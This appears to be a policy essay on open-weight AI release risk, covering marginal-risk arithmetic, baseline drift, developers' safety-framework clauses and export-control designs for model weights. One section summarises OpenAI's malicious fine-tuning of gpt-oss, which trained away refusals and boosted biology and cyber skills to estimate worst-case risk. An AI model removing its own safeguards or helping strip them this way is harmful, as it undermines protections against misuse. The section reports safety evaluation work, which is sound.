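The argument that a release matters little because others came first is an argument about marginal risk. To define it exactly, let *R*(*S*) be the harm that people should expect over some period when the set of available models and tools is *S*. The marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is then

*R*(*S* with *m*) − *R*(*S*).

The answer can depend on which models a developer includes in the baseline set *S*. The developer might include only open-weight models, or also hosted models that their owners could withdraw at any time. It might assess those models as released, or as they would be after an attacker had fine-tuned them. Zhang warns that results can mislead because evaluators find it hard to agree on a shared baseline.

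The order of release matters too. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical companies, have equally capable models. Publishing either model would raise expected harm from 100 to 120, and publishing the other as well would raise it to 121. The first release therefore has a marginal risk of 20, and the second has a marginal risk of 1. A cautious company that judges its own release by marginal risk would rather go second.

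The two figures add up to the true increase of 21, but they no longer do if companies include expected releases in the baseline. If Alder and Birch each assume that the other will publish soon anyway, each calculates a marginal risk of 1. Both consider publishing justified and go ahead, and expected harm rises by 21.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could by fine-tuning it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

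They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without much loss of ability. Then they trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss on public and internal datasets and gave it a web browser. It had trouble finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. They blocked websites that held the solutions.

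Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed-weight model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
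|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge about biological threats | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Within the margin of error of all three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Clearly better | Worse |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About equal |
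| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | No comparison | Worse |
| Simulated network attacks without hints | No comparison | Both scored zero |

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss added little to what was already public. Its direct evidence came from biology, because the cybersecurity comparison used only o3. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested only DeepSeek's model because it finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out.

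Extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That may be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

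OpenAI gave more weight to the comparison with existing technology than it had in earlier releases, because it could do little once the weights were out. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier, and that these findings contributed to the release decision. They did not present the comparison as sufficient reason to release. gpt-oss was also below o3 overall, and o3 was below the High threshold, so OpenAI could have defended the release on that ground even if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had published nothing.

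The comparison probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of what an attacker could make from DeepSeek's model, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm and did not do the same to its rivals. But the researchers also say they may have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker with better data might get more harmful capability from the weights.

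A small difference between models can also hide how capable they are. Zhang notes that on the test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts. A new model that matches those models has low marginal risk on that measure, even though it is nearly as good as an expert.

### How the baseline drifts

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten developers publish in turn, and each release adds 5 percent to the risk left by the one before. If risk starts at 100, it reaches 105 after the first release, about 128 after the fifth and about 163 after the tenth. Total risk has risen by about 63 percent, although each increase looked small on its own. If a 10 percent limit had been measured from the original level, the second release would already have exceeded it.

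Evaluators might not notice small increases in capability from one release to the next. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their tests have margins of error of several percentage points. Ten developers in a row could each correctly find that their model's score was within the margin of error of the previous model's.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns, and Tse and colleagues repeat, that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a substantial one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. OpenAI's researchers recognized this problem in their own method and advised developers to consider absolute risk too, so that a series of releases does not "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any obvious jump.

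Actual risk may not grow so steadily. Defenders also use the published models, software companies fix flaws, and DNA suppliers can screen orders. If those defences improve by 5 percent between releases, total risk may not rise. Test scores don't measure these defences, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding from them either that risk has risen or that it hasn't.

Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably reply that the tenth developer's release raises risk only from 155 to 163, so keeping that model private would avoid about 8 points of added risk and leave the other 55 in place. It makes little sense to hold the tenth developer responsible for harm that nine others have already done. Withholding the model would also deny users its benefits while public risk stayed nearly as high.

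This is right about a single release if it doesn't affect what other developers do. But developers watch one another. Moonshot used other companies' models to decide how much hacking ability to leave in Kimi K3.1 Pro, and OpenAI used Chinese models the same way. If each release has a 50 percent chance of prompting another that would not otherwise have happened, a release that directly adds 5 points of expected harm causes about 10.5 points over the whole chain, but the ordinary calculation includes only the 5.

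The reply is even weaker as a defence of a general rule. A developer can reasonably disclaim responsibility for earlier releases, but a government that adopts a marginal-risk test is choosing how to judge all ten, so it is responsible for the full 63 percent.

Tse and colleagues try to use both measures. They would have developers suspend any release that crosses fixed red lines, such as those for biological threats, whatever else is available. Below those lines, the amount of testing would depend on how a model compares with the best closed-weight models, and models well behind would get the lightest checks. These testing requirements change as closed models improve. When a US company launches a much stronger closed model, an open-weight model that needed thorough testing last month may qualify for simplified evaluation, even though its abilities haven't changed. Tse and colleagues partly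 correct for this by asking developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold.

### What company policies allow when a rival releases first

Most leading developers have a safety policy that commits them to certain safeguards once a model reaches a given capability. A rival's release can weaken some of these commitments. The clauses below come from versions published in 2024 and 2025 and may have changed since.

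OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had the most explicit clause, which let OpenAI lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI did not need this clause to release gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High capability.

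Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision that could apply earlier. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. The policy justified this with the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic would add little extra risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. Because a competitor only had to be close to the threshold, two companies could each have cited the other as a reason to lower safeguards before either had released anything.

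Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 made the comparison with other models part of the threshold itself. A model reached the critical level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. If a rival's public model already enabled the same scenario, Meta's would arguably no longer do so uniquely. Meta would not have had to relax a safeguard or announce an exception, because its model might never reach the critical level.

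Google DeepMind's framework of the same month was vaguer. The company argued that one developer's security measures do much less good if the rest of the industry does not adopt them, and presented its stronger measures as recommendations for everyone. The company could therefore do less if others did less, but it did not say when it would.

All four policies leave the decision to the company, so they resemble a foreign availability finding more than a floating threshold. OpenAI's conditions are the strictest, but even they give the least careful rival a lot of influence over OpenAI's safeguards. If a competitor's safeguards become very weak, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective requires only that it do better than that competitor. The main constraint is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition has been met.

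## Rules that keep the exemption but weaken the incentive

A government can exempt public files from licensing and still give people less reason to make files public. Two hypothetical cases help compare the ways of doing this. In the first, a thief posts Birch's controlled weights on a file-sharing network. In the second, Cedar, a Chinese developer, lawfully publishes a model that matches Birch's. In both, Alder has a comparable closed-weight model that needs an export licence, and it wants that requirement lifted. Some designs also affect a developer that moves first, as Birch would if it published its own weights in February to beat a March deadline.

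### Giving leaks no legal effect

US secrecy rules already disregard leaks. Under section 1.1(c) of Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, information does not lose its classified status automatically after an unauthorised disclosure of "identical or similar information", so officials must go on protecting a secret document that newspapers have printed. The word "similar" matters for Alder, because a rule on weights with the same wording would keep both Birch's model and Alder's under control after the theft.

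The order applies only to information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, so it would not cover most companies' weights. It also makes secrecy much harder to restore after an authorised release. An agency head can reclassify the information only if, among other conditions, the government can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention, which would be impossible for the weights of a popular model.

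The State Department tried to put a similar principle into the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control weapons and the technical data needed to make or repair them. The ITAR exempt information in the public domain. The department's June 2015 proposal, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), would have kept technical data under control if someone had made it public without permission from the department, the Pentagon's security review office or another authorised official. People who passed the data on would have broken the law only if they knew that nobody had authorised the original release. Officials could have informed them of this by sending a notice.

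The State Department received about 12,787 comments on the proposal, according to the district court in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State*. Grassley and Johnson (2015), who chaired two Senate committees, wrote that the scheme appeared to act as a prior restraint on speech. They asked whether a gun owner would need permission to post a video about cleaning an AR-15. Burns (2015) objected that the proposal had no time limit, so a defence company would have had to check everything it had ever put online.

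The department had said in the proposal that the requirement was not new. But Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015) quoted a court filing from the *Bernstein* encryption case in which the department had dismissed the same reading of the exemption as unreasonable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) made a similar argument against the existing ITAR in a court brief that December, saying that review before publication was an unlawful prior restraint.

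The department never adopted the provision. A year later, its *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) revised other definitions and left this one for a separate rulemaking. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020) that information available in bookstores and libraries is in the public domain whether or not the government authorised its release. It also held that the department's contrary reading had no effect because the existing text was clear. The court did not decide the status of material taken from the internet, because the law firm that brought the case had not mentioned such material in its complaint.

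Most of these objections concern government permission. A rule could instead exempt model weights only if their owner had agreed to the release. Birch could then publish its own weights without anyone else's permission, but a leak by a thief would not exempt them or raise a threshold for Alder. In 2025, BIS limited one exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule to "intentional" publication but left that word out of its notes on published weights.

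An owner-consent rule works well in the leak case. Foreign buyers can still find Birch's weights, but Alder's model stays controlled, and American companies that know the file is stolen cannot lawfully export it. The rule makes no difference when Cedar publishes, because Cedar owns its model. It also doesn't stop Birch from publishing early.

The rule's main drawback is that officials have to establish who consented. Users could not tell at first whether the leaked Mistral model was a deliberate release, and two companies disputed the right to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5. Owners may also consent only after a leak. Once a thief has posted Birch's weights, Birch has lost its exclusivity, so it gives up almost nothing by approving the leak and claiming the exemption. To prevent this, the government would have to disregard consent given after a leak.

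### Named exceptions to publication

Regulators can also list kinds of items that stay controlled even after publication. The current eCFR text of section 734.7 lists two. Paragraph (b) covers published encryption software, except programs in machine-readable form whose source code meets certain conditions. Paragraph (c) covers files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that are posted online in a format ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

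Both exceptions depend on the form of the material. In its 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept notes that exclude a printed book of encryption source code from the regulations but not the electronic version. This lets people discuss an idea while the government restricts the file that puts it to use. The distinction would suit weights fairly well. Researchers could still publish papers about a model, and nobody would evade the control by printing the weights, since a trillion numbers at 5,000 a page would fill 200 million pages.

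The firearm exception followed a long dispute over Defense Distributed, a company that wanted to publish gun designs online. The company sued the State Department, claiming that the ITAR imposed an arbitrary prior restraint on its files (*Order Invalidating Temporary Modification and Letter*, 2019). A lower court put the public interest in national security first, and the Fifth Circuit (2016) then refused to suspend the rules while the case went on. The department later agreed to let the company publish the files, but the 2019 order struck down that decision. BIS added paragraph (c) in January 2020.

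A third exception could cover the weights of especially dangerous models. It would keep Birch's stolen file under control even if no one found out who posted it. It would also deal with first movers, because Birch would need a licence to put its weights on a website that foreigners can open. If the exception covered files already online, Birch could not escape it by publishing in February.

This would hardly affect Cedar. US export law generally applies to items inside the country, so an American hosting site might need a licence to send Cedar's model abroad, even back to China, but foreign users would download it from a site outside the US.

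Such a rule would severely restrict free speech, since Birch would need the government's permission to publish its own work. BIS would also have to define the class of dangerous models in advance. Encryption software and gun files are fairly easy to recognise, but a definition based on training compute would miss an efficient model such as DeepSeek V3. A milder version could follow the 2000 rule for encryption source code, under which BIS's predecessor let developers post code as long as they notified the bureau. Officials would be warned of a release but could not refuse it.

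### A decision by officials

A control can continue until officials decide to lift it, rather than lapsing automatically. The foreign availability procedure works this way for comparable items. The ITAR also require a decision for some published material. According to the definition reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34* (checked in February 2026), general public release puts information in the public domain only after the responsible agency has approved it, although sale in a bookstore needs no approval.

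A floating threshold for weights could include the same step. When a strong model became public, Alder could apply to have its own model decontrolled. Officials would have a set time to test both models and could refuse the application.

Delay and uncertainty both make decontrol less valuable. In the earlier example, Birch expected $40 million from decontrol and $100 million from wider adoption. Suppose that the $40 million would arrive evenly over a year, after which a newer model replaces Birch's. If officials take four months to decide and refuse half of all applications, the expected gain falls to

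$40 million × 8/12 × 1/2 ≈ $13 million.

Decontrol then affects Birch's decision only if exclusivity is worth between $100 million and about $113 million. Under an automatic lapse, the upper limit is $140 million.

Officials can easily handle the leak case by refusing to count stolen weights. In Cedar's case, they can check whether its model matches Alder's at the ability that worried them, such as finding software flaws, and reject the application if only the average scores are close. But if the models do match at that ability, careful review doesn't solve the problem, because officials must still either lift the control on Alder's model or keep a control that foreign buyers can avoid by using Cedar's.

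Reviews also take time. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, a four-month review extends the control to ten months, by which time the model may be out of date. If the control lapses when officials miss their deadline, an understaffed agency will decontrol models that nobody has tested. If the control continues, the agency can refuse an application by ignoring it. A human decision may also be careless. GAO repeatedly found that officials had raised the limits for computer exports without good evidence that comparable machines were available.

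### A fixed baseline

A floating threshold rises because officials compare each model with the latest published ones. If they instead compared it with what was available on a fixed date, later releases would not raise the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a baseline of this kind. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This baseline predates ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot classify a model as less dangerous merely because other chatbots offer the same help. OpenAI used this measure when it judged gpt-oss to be below High in biology, regardless of what DeepSeek or Alibaba had published.

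The 2021 baseline was still in use in 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, repeats it in the second of three risk tiers. When OpenAI (2026) announced that document on 28 May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's thresholds, to a model that had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

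Other parts of OpenAI's rules are less firmly fixed. The 2025 framework measures a model's contribution to AI research against a 2024 baseline, but its cybersecurity thresholds have no date. The lowest tier for biological and chemical risks in the 2026 document compares a model with "publicly available information or search engines", and search engines now give AI-written answers. As the previous section described, OpenAI may also relax its safeguards after a rival's release. A competitor can therefore weaken the safeguards required for a model rated High in biology, even though it cannot change the rating.

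A government could fix an export threshold in the same way. Suppose it controlled closed models that scored above 900 on CAISI's capability scale, and Alder's model scored 950. If Cedar published a model that scored 1,000, a floating threshold would free Alder's model, but a fixed one would not. Under the fixed threshold, a theft from Birch or an early release by Birch would not free Alder's model either.

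If the baseline stays fixed, the control eventually covers ordinary technology. Without repeated increases, the US computer limit of 1992 would have covered ordinary desktop machines by 2004. An old baseline is also hard to test against. To measure how much a model adds to the tools of 2021, researchers need a comparison group that works without modern AI, which is now built into search engines and office software.

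Regular reviews would keep the baseline reasonably up to date, but they would also bring back some of the incentive. A company that expected a new baseline in June would have a reason to publish in May, or to hope that somebody else did. Longer gaps between reviews would reduce this problem but leave the rule more outdated.

### Leaving other AI models out of the comparison

A baseline can also change over time but exclude AI. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote partly to comply, describes these risks as including a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The statute's definition appears to leave out information already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model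 (a large general-purpose AI model).

A developer could thus argue that its model only repeats information found in a textbook, but not that it only repeats information available from Kimi K3. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly tracks a danger only if people could not already cause the harm with existing tools "without access to frontier AI". OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example, so its test both uses a fixed date and excludes AI.

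SB 53 does not regulate model exports, but a government could use its comparison in an export rule. Under that rule, a leak or release of Birch's or Cedar's weights would not change how Alder's are controlled. The baseline would still rise when someone published a better textbook, so it would go out of date more slowly than a baseline fixed in 2021.

One possible loophole is that someone could ask a model thousands of dangerous questions and post the answers on an ordinary website. A developer might then argue that the information has a source other than a foundation model. A first mover could find this attractive because posting text is much less expensive than giving away weights. Officials could refuse to count AI-written text, but they would often struggle to identify it.

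The design is also better suited to deciding which models need safeguards and testing than which need an export licence, because its comparison measures danger better than it predicts what a licence would achieve. If Alder's model could help a novice make a weapon, it remains just as dangerous after Cedar publishes a model that gives the same help. But requiring a licence for Alder's weights no longer keeps that help from anyone who can run Cedar's model.

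### Freeing only the published file

The easiest change is to drop the floating threshold and exempt only published weights. Section 734.7(a) already works this way and, according to press descriptions, so does China's draft catalogue.

Under this design, Alder gains nothing from anyone else's release, so it has no reason to pay for a leak, fund an open rival or wait for Birch to go first. Birch also gains little, especially if the government keeps its controls on private models built on the published one.

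Officials would then need to decide when a modified model stops being the published one. In a similar case about technical data, the Second Circuit treated a change of typeface or layout as harmless, but held that changing the technical content would create new data that needed a licence. By analogy, converting weights to another file format changes only their form, while further training changes their content. Rounding the weights so that a model runs on cheaper hardware falls in between, though it rarely makes the model more capable.

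If a thief posts Birch's weights, the stolen file becomes exempt but Alder's model does not. Combining this design with an owner-consent rule would keep the stolen file controlled too. If Cedar publishes, its file is exempt and Alder still needs a licence, so foreign customers who want their own copy of a model may choose Cedar's. American encryption companies made the same complaint in the 1990s. The loss is probably smaller for AI companies, which mostly sell hosted access. Alder could also still apply for a finding of foreign availability.

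This design needs no benchmark, no estimate of training compute and no judgement about which models are comparable. It also fits the futility argument closely, because it decontrols only files that foreign buyers can already download.

### Common release limits

All of these designs assume that Cedar will publish. Governments could try to prevent that by agreeing on limits that apply in every country with leading developers. For example, they might ban anyone from publishing weights above a certain level of biological or cyber capability until government testers have examined them.

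Existing agreements are a poor basis for this. The Wassenaar Arrangement exempts public-domain technology, and China is not a member. A new agreement would have to limit publication itself. Some practical groundwork exists. British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot published its weights, and China's draft catalogue could give Beijing a say over some open releases.

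One country outside the agreement could undo much of its benefit. Suppose that developers in each of five countries have a 20 percent chance of publishing a model above the limit in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. If four of the countries join and cut their own chances to 2 percent each, the total falls to

1 − 0.98^4 × 0.8 ≈ 26 percent.

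That is a large improvement, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the fifth country. The risk would still be 20 percent even if the other four complied perfectly. An agreement without China would achieve little at present, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Beijing would probably want something in return. Chinese companies publish partly because they lack the chips to serve every customer themselves, so a limit on publication would hurt them more than it would hurt their American competitors. Easier access to chips is an obvious offer, but it would weaken the controls that Washington has relied on most.

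Violations would be easier to detect than those of many arms agreements, because everyone can see a published model. Proving who was responsible could be harder, since a government that wanted a model released could arrange an anonymous leak and deny any part in it. The agreement would also do little to prevent actual theft, although its members could promise to secure their developers' weights and prosecute people who post stolen ones.

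In the United States, a ban on publishing models before government testing would face the same First Amendment challenge as the State Department's proposal. It would also keep strong models from defenders and researchers who need their own copies, and companies that sell closed models might lobby for the ban to cover more models than safety requires. These drawbacks are easier to justify if only a few extremely dangerous abilities trigger the ban.

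### Why leaks are easier to answer

A leak involves a wrong, and the law can refuse to let anyone benefit from that wrong. The government can disregard stolen weights and still accept that an owner may publish its own. Cedar has done nothing wrong, so officials who want to disregard its release need another reason to treat a real competitor as if it did not exist.

Disregarding a leak also loses Alder fewer sales than disregarding Cedar's model would. Many companies avoid stolen weights because the owner could sue them and a thief offers no technical support or updates. Businesses generally respected Meta's ban on commercial use even after the LLaMA leak. Alder therefore loses few sales when a pirated copy of Birch's model is the only alternative. Cedar's model is a much better substitute because its customers get a licence and technical support.

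Public leaks of major models are also rare, while strong Chinese releases now arrive every few months. An availability test can therefore leave out the occasional leak and still closely reflect what people can download. If it left out every foreign release, the rule would soon control models that are worse than the freely available ones.

These legal remedies don't make the leaked weights less dangerous. A foreign intelligence service can use Birch's model as easily as Cedar's, and copyright won't deter it. The remedies reduce the reward for leaking and preserve the controls on other companies' models, but only good security keeps the weights from getting out.

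| Design | Theft of Birch's weights | Lawful release by Cedar | Early release by Birch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard leaks | Frees nothing | No remedy | No remedy if owners may consent | Disputes over consent |
| Named exception | File stays under control | Reaches only copies in the US | Birch needs a licence | Limits on speech |
| Decision by officials | Officials can refuse to count it | Screens out false matches | Smaller reward | Delay and error |
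| Fixed baseline | Alder stays under control | Alder stays under control | No effect on the threshold | Goes out of date |
| No comparison with other AI | Alder stays under control | Alder stays under control | Little effect, apart from the loophole | Ignores real substitutes |
| Free only the published file | Frees only that file | Frees only that file | Little reward | Some lost sales |
| Common release limits | Little effect | Could prevent it | Could prevent it | Needs China; limits on speech |
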